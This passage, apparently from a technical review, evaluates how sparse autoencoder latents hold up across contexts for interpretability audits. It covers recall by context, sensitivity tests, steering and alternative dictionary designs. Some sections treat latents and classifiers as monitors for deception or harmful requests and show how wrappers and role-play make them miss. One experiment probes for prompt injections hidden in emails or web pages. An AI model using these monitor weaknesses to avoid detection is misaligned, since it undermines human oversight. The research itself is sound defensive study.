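There is good evidence that many dictionaries learn a shared core of latents. The evidence that the remaining latents would also become stable in a large enough dictionary is much weaker, and it comes from models that produce one vector for a whole text. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream, but only in two fairly small language models. Their advice to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task is sensible for an audit whether or not the remaining latents would become stable.

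The effect of context dependence on the theorems depends on how the direction changes. If French has one direction in prose and another in chat, the first condition can still hold as long as the list of features includes "French in prose" and "French in chat" separately. The second condition can also hold, with $\gamma$ up to 0.71 if the two directions are 60° apart. If they are only 10° apart, $\gamma$ can be at most 0.12, and the guarantees are much weaker. The third condition fails whenever $K$ is at least two, because the two kinds of French never occur on the same token, so the uniqueness theorem no longer applies.

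The recovery theorem can still apply, since it doesn't need the two to occur together. But it guarantees one latent for French in prose and another for French in chat, not a general French latent, which isn't among the features to recover.

A direction that turns continuously can't be listed this way, because neighbouring directions would be arbitrarily close and the second condition would fail. It fits the theory only if a few fixed directions span the whole range and their strengths change together. Peng and colleagues take this view of manifolds, and small groups of their latents recovered curved arrangements of dates and colours. An auditor would then have to interpret the latents in each group together.

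The recovery theorem is least reassuring for rare contexts. If a concept appears on 1% of tokens and only 1% of those tokens are in a given context, the version for that context appears on one token in 10,000. The theorem guarantees recovery only if that version is still common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out.

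## Checking that a latent fires and acts the same way in new contexts

A latent can do well on the examples an auditor used to choose it and still fail in contexts those examples left out. It may not fire even though the concept is present, or it may fire as usual, but removing it changes the output differently than it did in the original examples. Auditors need to check for these two failures separately.

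### Recall in each context

In this invented example, an auditor has 1,000 labelled passages in which someone deceives someone else, and a dictionary with one latent labelled "deception":

| Context | Passages with deception | Passages where the latent fires | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Chat transcripts | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Role-play | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 665 | 66.5% |

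The overall recall of 66.5% isn't close to the recall in any of the three contexts, and it depends on how many passages come from each. With 100 prose passages and 600 role-plays, the same latent would have an overall recall of 21.5%.

The latent's top-activating examples would show none of this, because they can't include the 335 passages it missed. Even if the latent fired equally strongly in all three contexts, a random sample of 20 from the 665 passages it fired on would include a role-play only about one time in seven. The auditor would probably read 20 clear cases of deception, nearly all in prose, and have no reason to doubt the label.

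The auditor also needs a large enough sample from each context. Five firings in 100 role-plays put the true recall between roughly 2% and 11%. With only 10 role-plays, the auditor would most likely see no firings, a result that is also compatible with a recall of 25%.

Passage length can distort the comparison. If a passage counts as detected when the latent fires on any of its tokens, a latent that fires by accident on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, will "detect" 87% of 200-token passages. Measuring the detection rate on passages of the same length without deception, taken from each context, would reveal this problem.

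A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a latent detects its concept, because a latent that never fires has no false alarms. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* warns that latents can exclude unfamiliar inputs and still detect their concept poorly. In its tests on photographs, a linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 of 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of TopK latents and 0.752 for ReLU latents. Part of the gap may exist because the classifier and the combinations were supervised differently. Still, a table of recall by context should include a probe on the raw activations.

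### Testing thousands of latents without labels

Collecting labelled passages for every latent in a large dictionary would take far too long, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1 mini write the test passages. For each latent, they gave the model 15 short snippets on which the latent fires, each with 10 tokens on either side of the token where it fires, and had it write 10 new texts like them. The latent's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of new texts on which it fires. They left the latent's label out of the prompt because in early trials labels made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the labels were too general.

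They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 tested latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts per latent, a latent with a true recall of 70% would fire on half or fewer about 15% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore have a higher true recall than the test measured, but chance is very unlikely to explain a latent firing on a fifth or fewer.

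Human judges compared 62 of the imitations that had failed to activate a latent with real snippets that did activate it. They rated 79% of the imitations indistinguishable from the snippets, close to the 83% for further real examples, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures either.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given width, dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity. Splitting and absorption would produce both trends, but the experiment didn't show what caused individual misses.

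These averages come from a test that is much easier than an audit. The test left out latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped firing once the snippet was cut short. The second group probably includes many latents that depend on earlier text. Together, the two exclusions removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The new texts also imitate passages where the latent already fires. In the invented example, most of the 15 snippets would probably be prose, so the deception latent could score about 0.95 while missing nearly every role-play.

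Low sensitivity is therefore a good reason to reject a latent, but high sensitivity is little evidence that the latent will fire in other contexts. An auditor could adapt the method by asking the writer to rewrite each snippet as a chat message, a role-play or a Portuguese text, then having people check that each new version is still deceptive.

### The same request in different surroundings

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a phrase fixed and changed the text around it. They used 1,000 short prompts, such as a sentence about Maya buying two tickets for a jazz concert, and made 15 versions of each prompt for each of six kinds of change. They compared the codes on the last token of the fixed phrase, using 27 dictionaries from eight language models.

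| Change | Example | Active latents that stopped firing |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 47% |
| Distractor | A note about bicycles, which the model should ignore, comes first | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | A request to restate and answer the prompt comes first | 45% |
| Format wrapper | The label "Prompt:" comes first | 48% |
| Punctuation | A comma appears after "tickets" | 19% |
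| Word substitution | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 13% |

The added contexts and wrappers switched off nearly half of the active latents and switched on about as many new ones. The two local edits had a much smaller effect. They also provide the harmless-edit baseline missing from Bolik and colleagues' test, in which one adjective switched off about half of a noun's latents in deeper layers. The comparison is rough because the models and dictionaries differ, but small edits in general don't seem to cause losses that large.

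Some of this turnover is correct, because the activation does contain information about the added sentence. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the inserted text in a small Pythia model, the largest recurring changes shrank to less than a tenth of their original size. Like the adjective test, the count ignores how strongly each latent fired. It also doesn't measure the miss rate for any particular concept, so an auditor still needs passages with that concept to find out whether its latent fires inside a wrapper.

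Groups of latents may be more reliable than individual latents. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on the codes of one Gemma and one Llama model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then changed the prompts without retraining the classifiers. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the change. That is a small share given how many latents had switched, but even on unchanged prompts the classifiers missed 23% of harmful requests for the Gemma model and 33% for the Llama model.

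For each prompt, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents that changed greatly and in the same direction across several versions of it. Resetting only those latents to their original values in the classifier's input reversed about 72% of its errors on other changed versions of the prompt. The same method could help an auditor find the latents that make a monitor fragile, although this experiment changed only the classifier's input, not what the language model wrote.

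### Ambiguous words

Sometimes a latent should stop firing when the context changes. "Space" can mean the region beyond the Earth or a gap between someone's teeth, and a latent for one meaning shouldn't fire on the other. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest.

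For each pair they compared the latent that fires most strongly on the word in one sentence with the strongest in the other. They calculated two rates:

- recall, here the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent
- specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents.

Neither recall nor specificity is enough alone. A latent that fires on the word "space" regardless of meaning has perfect recall and no specificity. If the top latent changes with the rest of the sentence, specificity is high and recall is low. A dictionary with separate latents for one meaning in different contexts would also produce this second pattern.

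In GPT-2 small, specificity was generally higher in deeper layers, where the model has had more chances to use the surrounding words. Minegishi and colleagues found that ReLU dictionaries had the best F1, followed by JumpReLU and TopK. Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite for sensitivity, with ReLU dictionaries performing worst in Gemma 2 2B and among the worst in Pythia. Minegishi and colleagues by default trained their dictionaries on sentences from the dataset used for the test, so their ranking may not apply to large dictionaries trained on web text. The two tests also measure different things, and a dictionary design that separates meanings well doesn't necessarily produce latents that fire reliably.

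An audit's test set for deception should include sentences such as "the files lie on the desk" and honest role-plays, so that a latent can't pass by responding only to the word "lie" or to the role-play format.

### Removing one latent in many contexts

A latent that fires in every context could still contribute something different in each. Hoang and colleagues measured this with their Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B after layer 12, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each: ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK.

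For latent $j$ in context $c$, they replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction $\bar h$ and run the rest of the model. They then do the same without the latent's contribution $z_j d_j$. If $\phi_c$ is the map from the activation to the logits (the scores of all possible next tokens), the effect of removal is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c(\bar h - z_j d_j) - \phi_c(\bar h).$$

Starting from the reconstruction matters because comparing with the original activation would mix the latent's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error. But the model may process a reconstruction somewhat differently from a real activation, so the effects may differ slightly from those in normal use.

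Repeating this in up to 64 contexts gives a cloud of effects for each latent. To compare directions separately from sizes, Hoang and colleagues scale every effect to length one, giving $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and calculate the average cosine between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k .$$

A value near 1 means that removal pushes the logits in the same direction every time. A low value has several possible causes, so the method then tests whether the effects lie along one line with opposite signs, form a few distinct clusters, or vary within a subspace of a few dimensions. It assigns the first shape that fits. If none fits, it classifies the effects as diffuse or leaves their geometry undefined.

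### Value-like and pointer-like latents

Hoang and colleagues expected that whether a latent fires and acts the same way in new contexts would depend on its function. A value-like latent carries fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like latent supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as copying the word that followed the previous occurrence of a phrase.

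They found value-like latents with a dataset of cities, by searching for a small group of latents that could transfer one city's country to another without changing attributes such as its language. Pointer-like latents came from four tasks:

- copying a word from earlier in a random sequence
- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words
- completing rules about invented words
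- translating a word after several examples, which also draws on the model's stored vocabulary.

A pointer-like latent had to fire in at least 90% of a task's examples, and just as consistently within most of the prompt templates. These were the results:

| Latents | Number tested | One direction | A few dimensions | Opposite signs or clusters | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
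| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 31.0% | 66.5% |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 0.9% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 0.2% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

The pointer-like total counts a latent once for each task that selected it. For value-like latents, the table includes only those with at least eight usable contexts, which leaves out 8,750.

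One-directional effects were rare, with 25 cases among more than 10,000 value-like latents and 3 among the pointer-like ones. Value-like latents more often had effects that stayed within a few dimensions. A large share of the latents, including two thirds of the pointer-like ones, were undefined, which limits what else one can conclude. The method found no supported description for these latents, but that doesn't show they are diffuse.

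A latent with a scattered cloud can still be important. Removing nine pointer-like TopK latents together cut accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A latent can also do the same thing in every context and still have a $C$ of zero. Suppose a latent helps the model copy words, and removing it lowers only the score of the word to be copied. If that word is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, the two effects are perpendicular, and across many such words $C$ is zero. If we instead measured the drop in the correct answer's score, the latent's effect would be perfectly consistent.

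The standard is also strict for value-like latents, because it compares effects over the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a latent lowers the score of "France" by the same amount in every context but also causes unrelated changes that are twice as large and differ each time. The average cosine is then only $1/(1+2^2) = 0.2$.

An auditor should therefore choose the outcome of interest first and measure the effect on it in each context. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) did this with GPT-2 latents for people's names, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right one of two names. It reports that when a name was the correct answer, removing its latent reduced its lead over the other name by 0.67 logits on average, and that removing the latent had almost no effect otherwise. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden this clear and specific effect.

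### How much later layers contribute

Each latent's decoder direction is fixed, so removing the latent changes the layer-12 activation in the same direction in every context. All the variation in direction that Hoang and colleagues measured must therefore come from attention and other computations in later layers, and from the final normalisation. About half of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers come after the removal.

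The final normalisation alone probably can't account for much of the scatter. Suppose a latent's contribution is 0.3 times as long as the rest of the activation and perpendicular to it. If the model only rescaled the activation to a fixed length, removing the latent would change the result in nearly the same direction in any two contexts (a cosine of 0.98), even if the rest of the activation were completely different. So most of the variation before the conversion to logits would have to come from the later layers.

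The experiment can't distinguish between two remaining explanations. The latent may represent one concept that later layers use in different ways, as they should if the right answer depends on the prompt. Or it may mix several concepts that matter in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may spread out only in later layers, and suggest measuring it at successive layers to find where this happens.

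Other work suggests that both the layers and the dictionary matter. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of latents that respond to a single word, for which the expected effect is clear. Removal lowered that word's score in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. In early layers it disrupted the layers that followed, while in late layers it changed the output directly. That fits the explanation based on later layers. But Cho, Wu and colleagues also report that, in the same language model, removing a latent from one family of dictionaries could destroy the prediction of a word, while the model recovered almost at once when the latent came from another family. The later layers were the same, so the dictionaries must account for that difference.

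If a latent's effects vary between contexts, an auditor can get some evidence about whether the latent is the cause by removing a probe's direction for the concept in the same contexts. If the effects of removing that direction vary as much as the latent's effects, the latent is probably not the cause. The auditor can also reword a prompt without changing its context and use the variation between rewordings as a baseline for the variation between contexts.

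A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret than one whose effect varies with context. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of latents for a model's personas, explains that removal understates a latent's role because other latents may carry the same information and the model may recover it from other tokens. After 15 removals of name latents, the correct name's average lead had fallen only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, which illustrates how well a model can compensate. If removing a deception latent changes nothing in a role-play, the auditor should remove the whole group of related latents on every relevant token before deciding that they don't matter there.

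### Steering with a fixed vector

Steering usually adds the same vector in every context, so it depends on later layers responding to that vector the same way each time. The removal experiments make this doubtful for most latents. If a latent's effects span a few dimensions, steering with it may also change related outputs, such as a city's language along with its country. Steering has a more basic problem with pointer-like latents, because a fixed vector can't specify which word from the prompt the model should copy.

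This evidence is indirect because Hoang and colleagues removed latents at their natural strength from contexts where they were active, whereas steering often adds a latent much more strongly where it was inactive. Lampinen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their experiment, a direction that initially favoured "yes" favoured "no" on some questions after a long conversation.

Steering can be unreliable even when a concept's direction hasn't changed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that directions are fixed but overlap. For any one input, the ideal steering vector leads from its current representation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A vector estimated from many inputs also has a part perpendicular to this ideal direction, which strengthens or weakens other concepts. Whether that part helps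 or hinders steering depends on the concepts already present in the input. The paper proves that the part's size is predictable but its effect on a particular input is not. Experiments with 100 concepts are consistent with the theory. Under this theory, an auditor could see a vector succeed in prose and fail in chat even if the model represents the concept identically in both.

Context-conditioned steering is meant to solve this problem by changing the intervention to suit the input. *IDEEA* (2026) does this without further training the model. It groups activations into clusters and matches those with the target concept to those without it, which gives several possible steering directions. For each new input, it uses either the nearest cluster's direction or the one that departs least from the current activation. This is similar to having a separate latent for each context and choosing between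 them automatically, so it can work only where the clusters cover the contexts in use.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) instead trains small additions to the weights that control attention in every layer. The additions stay fixed after training, but attention depends on the surrounding text, so they shift the activations differently in each context. On a benchmark that scores whether the output shows the requested concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, MetaSteer beat prompting, the best reference method, in all six models. In Gemma 2 2B its combined score was 1.51, compared with 1.05 for prompting. However, in five of the six models its outputs followed the instruction less well than the prompted ones. MetaSteer also learns from pairs of better and worse responses, so its advantage can't be attributed to context-dependence alone. Because it doesn't act through named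 latents, its success wouldn't show an auditor that any entry in a dictionary has the right label.

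## Choosing a dictionary that allows for context

A design that fixes one failure may not help with another, so the choice of dictionary depends on which failures the tests found. The encoder is the first thing to consider because it limits which concepts any of the designs can detect.

Hindupur and colleagues rewrote the common encoders as projections. Each encoder computes one number per latent, $v = W^\top x + b$, and then moves $v$ to the nearest point in a set $S$ of permitted codes:

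$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2 .$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every code without negative entries. For TopK, it contains only those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second projection that determines whether each latent is on.

The permitted set gives ReLU and JumpReLU latents their flat boundaries. It also lets these encoders use one latent for a simple concept and several for a concept that needs more dimensions. TopK latents compete, which gives them more flexible, pyramid-shaped regions, but TopK uses the same number of latents for every token. Hindupur and colleagues also built an encoder, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and concepts of varying dimension, and they report that it finds concepts the other three miss. They conclude that no single design is best for every model.

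A ReLU latent has a flat boundary, so if it fires on two activations, it also fires on every activation between them. Suppose a feature points in the opposite direction during a role-play. The activation halfway between the two lacks the feature, so a latent that fires in both contexts must also fire when the feature is absent. If the two directions are instead 60° apart, one latent can fire correctly in both contexts, though it reconstructs neither exactly. That may be enough for an audit that only has to detect the concept.

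### Keeping a general latent active

If a specific latent has silenced a general one, the usual remedy is a Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues train it on the sum of several reconstruction errors,

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. The block sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ can stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

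The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. The activation is $p + c$, with $p$ for "begins with S" and $c$ for the word itself. Suppose the S latent is in the first block and the "short" latent is in a later one. The first block's squared error is 1 if the S latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption would lower the sum of the code by 0.59, which at λ = 0.1 reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.06, far less than the extra error of 1. This argument depends on the two latents being in different blocks, because if both are in the first, absorption still lowers the loss as it did before.

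Bussmann and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree of features in 20 dimensions, where each child occurs only with its parent. The ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when a child was present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also matched the true ones with only small overlaps. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka dictionaries had less absorption and did better at sparse probing and at erasing chosen concepts. They also tended to maintain their performance as they grew, whereas other designs got worse, but they left slightly more variance unexplained and took somewhat longer to train.

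Another likely drawback is hedging, because the first block is itself a narrow dictionary. An auditor might therefore find a general latent that fires reliably but also responds slightly to its most common special cases.

Less absorption doesn't guarantee that a latent fires in new contexts, since Matryoshka dictionaries showed the same weaknesses as other designs in the sensitivity and adjective tests.

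The nested loss could also help when the concept's direction changes, but only if the first block has too few latents to give each context its own. In the earlier example, a feature has two directions 60° apart. If the first block has only one latent for the feature, placing it on the bisector leaves an error of 0.25. A latent for one context leaves an error of 0.75 in the other, or 0.375 on average. The bisector latent is therefore better, unless the additional latents that correct it increase the loss by more than it reduces it. If the first block has two latents for the feature, the general latent disappears again. The nested loss also does little for a rare context, which barely affects the best single latent.

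### Separating blended latents

Levinson's joint training addresses latents that mix concepts. It trains a small meta-SAE on the decoder directions while the main SAE is still learning, and penalises each direction $d_i$ by

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly gets a penalty of 1, and one that it can't rebuild at all gets 0.37. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE. The main SAE moves its directions away from what the meta-SAE can rebuild, and the meta-SAE then adapts.

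Levinson compared this with ordinary training on GPT-2 large, using 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. At the best setting, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%. Levinson also tested the labels by having a language model use each one to tell real activating examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Inserting the reconstruction into GPT-2 raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made both the error and the correlations worse.

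These gains are small, and the first, the reduction in average correlation, may be smaller than it looks. Levinson's baseline had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215. Compared with those, the reduction would be only about 2%, assuming the training and measurements were comparable. On Gemma 2 9B, the dictionaries hadn't fully converged, and only one setting clearly improved the label scores.

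An ordinary latent for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training produced a separate latent for each. A latent for "let" became three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. Separating word senses would help with a deception latent that also fires on "lie" in "the files lie on the desk". However, most of the new latents had lower label scores than the ones they replaced; the two for "too" scored 0.68 and 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the original. The "let" latents could equally be a single concept split by context. The penalty doesn't distinguish a harmful blend from a useful general latent, so an auditor would have to measure recall by context again after joint training.

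### Giving a concept a whole subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi propose the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) for concepts that vary within a subspace. It groups latents into blocks of $r$. Block $k$ has an encoder $E_k$ that turns the activation $x$ into $r$ numbers, which may be negative, and a decoder $D_k$ with $r$ directions. For each token, a gate keeps the $s$ blocks with the largest norms $\lVert E_k x\rVert$ and sets the rest to zero. SASA doesn't penalize the individual numbers inside a block, which removes the incentive to split a feature among them.

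The two-context feature fits this design well. Its directions are $0.866\,m + 0.5\,e$ and $0.866\,m - 0.5\,e$, so a block that spans $m$ and $e$ gives the codes $(0.866, 0.5)$ and $(0.866, -0.5)$. Both codes have length 1, so the block fires equally strongly in either context, and the auditor can tell which context it is from the sign of the second number.

Training minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_* .$$

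The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix that maps an activation to the block's contribution. It pushes the block's unneeded dimensions to zero. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for one feature and one active block, the loss is lowest when the whole feature is in a single block.

The nuclear norm could be a problem for rare contexts. For one block, minimising the average loss over a feature's occurrences scales each direction by $1 - \lambda/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean squared strength along it, and drops the direction if $\mu < \lambda/2$. If only 1% of occurrences point in a second direction, 60° from the first, the smaller $\mu$ is about 0.0075. Any $\lambda$ above 0.015 then removes the dimension needed for the rare context, and the block would cover that context no better than a single latent does. Just above that threshold, the main direction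 shrinks by less than 1%.

The main evidence for SASA comes from first-letter tests of absorption. Compared with existing SAEs trained on twice as many tokens, SASA lowered the average absorption score from 37.2% to 6.6% on GPT-2 and from 24.0% to 18.3% on Mistral 7B. A stricter count of absorption fell from 49.6% to 4.7% on GPT-2 and from 23.3% to 11.9% on Mistral 7B.

The Mistral comparison is hard to interpret because the existing SAE had 285 active latents per token and SASA had 80. More active latents usually mean less absorption, which would favour the existing SAE. But they also create more chance overlaps, which inflate the average score. The stricter count should be less sensitive to those overlaps, so it is better evidence of an improvement.

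Dalili and Mahdavi also trained six designs on GPT-2 with the same data and number of tokens. SASA scored 0.046, compared with 0.114 for TopK, 0.192 for BatchTopK and 0.553 for JumpReLU. It explained 98.9% of the variance, against 99.3% for TopK, and their label scores were almost identical. This is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that part of the drop from 37.2% came from the weak baseline. A block also has several directions for representing a letter, so some of its advantage may come from the change of unit.

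One block of six directions in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues' clusters for days, months and years had 35 latents in total. The block is easier to find than those latents, but an auditor who sees it fire can't tell which kind of time expression caused it. Plotting the codes within the block separates the categories, but this is manual work, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they have no general method for interpreting positions inside a block. A deception block that also covered fiction and sarcasm would need the same work before it could be used as a monitor.

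### Separating what earlier text predicts

The remaining designs try to capture information that a token-by-token encoder misses. Lubana and colleagues split the changes in activations along a text into slow and fast halves of equal energy, then measured how similar SAE codes were to each half on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary codes scored about 0.54 for the fast half and 0.36 for the slow half, which is where concepts that persist for pages mostly appear.

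Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes each activation as

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t} .$$

An attention layer computes the predicted part $z_p$ from earlier tokens, using the current activation to weight them. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then encodes the remainder as the new part $z_n$. Only the new part is sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed stories, web text and code about as well as BatchTopK. The predicted part accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but little of the variance, most of which came from the new part.

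The most relevant test resembles the word-grid experiment, in which the relations between words exist only in the prompt. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma 500 words from a random walk along a graph with nine nodes. The predicted part clearly recovered the layout of the graph, while ordinary SAE codes recovered it only partially. They then replaced the last word's representation with that of another node. For four of the nodes, the model's next-word predictions changed to fit the new position, and no other code allowed this kind of edit.

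The method also separated user turns from assistant turns in chats better than ordinary codes did, although it was trained on the base model and tested on the instruction-tuned version.

The predicted part has no sparse list of latents to label, which is a drawback for an audit. If a character has been lying for several pages, the deception is probably predictable from earlier text, so much of it may fall in the part the auditor can't read latent by latent. Training can also fail. In Llama models, the new part often dominated and left the predicted part useless until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a layer about 80% of the way through Llama, the predicted part never became dominant, so the method seems to suit middle layers best.

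### Making latents last

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the whole code sparse and instead train some latents to stay steady. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level content and require it to reconstruct the activation alone, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An additional loss compares the high-level code $z_t$ with the code of the previous token, in the same text and in the other texts of the batch:

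$$-\log \frac{\exp s(z_t, z_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp s(z_t, z^{(j)}_{t-1})},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $j$ runs over the texts. The loss falls when neighbouring tokens have similar codes and tokens from different texts have different ones. A second term makes the same comparison starting from the previous token.

On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting dictionary explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE, and probes on its codes identified the subject of an exam question more accurately. In Pythia 160M, replacing the comparison between texts with a simple penalty on changes from token to token lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on the subject and by 10 on which question a token came from. Pairing each token with a random earlier one raised accuracy on the question by 11 points but lowered it on parts of speech by 10. The method therefore captures some information better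 and other information worse, so the auditor has to decide which matters.

Identifying which question a token came from is almost the opposite of recognising one concept in many contexts. The loss rewards giving two texts different codes even if both are deceptive, so it could encourage separate deception latents for a chat and a novel. The effect may be slight for a concept that seldom occurs twice in a batch. Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure recall for the same concept across contexts.

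The 20% share is also arbitrary. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent learn how long to last. They first showed that ordinary latents already have this property: after one fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction, and do so for longer in real documents than in ones stitched together from unrelated sentences. Their SAE gives every latent a running state,

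$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{j,t},$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the latent's sparse activation on the current token and $\lambda_j$ is its learned persistence. The decoder reads the states. Without new activations, a state with $\lambda_j = 0.5$ halves at every token, and one with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ halves after about 69. Most latents turned out to be fast, with a small group of slow ones.

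Persistent SAEs explained as much variance as BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and one percentage point less on Pythia 160M. Luo and colleagues also trained Temporal SAEs for comparison. The high-level latents were smoother than the low-level ones on Gemma, as in the original work, but rougher on Pythia. The fixed division between high-level and low-level latents may therefore not be reliable from one training run to another.

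The main test used prompt injection, where an email or web page contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. Luo and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe to detect injections at the end of the untrusted text, and applied it up to 350 tokens later without retraining. They used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't rely on the agent's harmful actions. Detection was best at the start with fast latents and ordinary SAEs, but it fell towards chance with distance. It declined less with the slow states. Pushing Gemma's activation along directions built from slow latents also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether it reported an injection.

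This is useful for monitoring but harder to use as evidence about the model, because a state can preserve an old activation that the language model no longer holds. At the maximum persistence of 0.999, a latent that fires once keeps 70% of its state after 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues think the slow latents also fire again on later tokens, and the steering result suggests that the latents' directions still affect the model. An auditor can separate carried-over state from new firing by reading $a_{j,t}$ alongside $h_{j,t}$. A fair comparison would also give an ordinary SAE the same memory by averaging its codes over earlier tokens.

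The other drawbacks are moderate. The states have more nonzero entries than the activations they are computed from, and slow latents are harder to label, with a label score of 0.79 on Gemma compared with 0.89 for fast ones. But the method adds only about 16,000 parameters, whereas Luo and colleagues estimate that the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion for a dictionary of that size.

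### One code for a whole turn

Sometimes an auditor wants to know about a response as a whole. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over one turn of a conversation and train an otherwise ordinary SAE on the result. Averaging mostly cancels details that change from token to token but keeps a topic or tone that lasts for the whole turn. Their SAE was trained on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B and had 32,768 latents, of which 128 were active per turn.

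In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The turn-averaged code included latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's list had latents for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake. When a language model judged which of two lists described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons on average. But the same judge chose at random after one change to how its answers began. Ordinary latents were better for identifying the right turn among ten, with 95.0% accuracy against 73.9% for turn-averaged latents.

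The averaged dictionary did worse on single tokens than predicting zero would. Its error was 1.80 times the activations' squared length, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary SAE. Averaging also weakens brief content. If 20 tokens of a 500-token answer are deceptive, the concept appears in the average at only 4% of its usual strength, which could easily fall below a latent's threshold. A combined dictionary reduced the token error to 0.17 and still reconstructed the averages well, but its lists won at most 31.5% of the comparisons.

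Der and colleagues also found that no architecture makes up for missing training data. Dictionaries trained only on the assistant's turns reconstructed user turns 1.5 to 3 times worse than assistant turns. Training on both roles cut the error on user turns by 53% to 63%, with no loss on assistant turns. Before changing the design, an auditor should therefore check whether the training data included the context where the dictionary fails.

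### Matching the design to the failure

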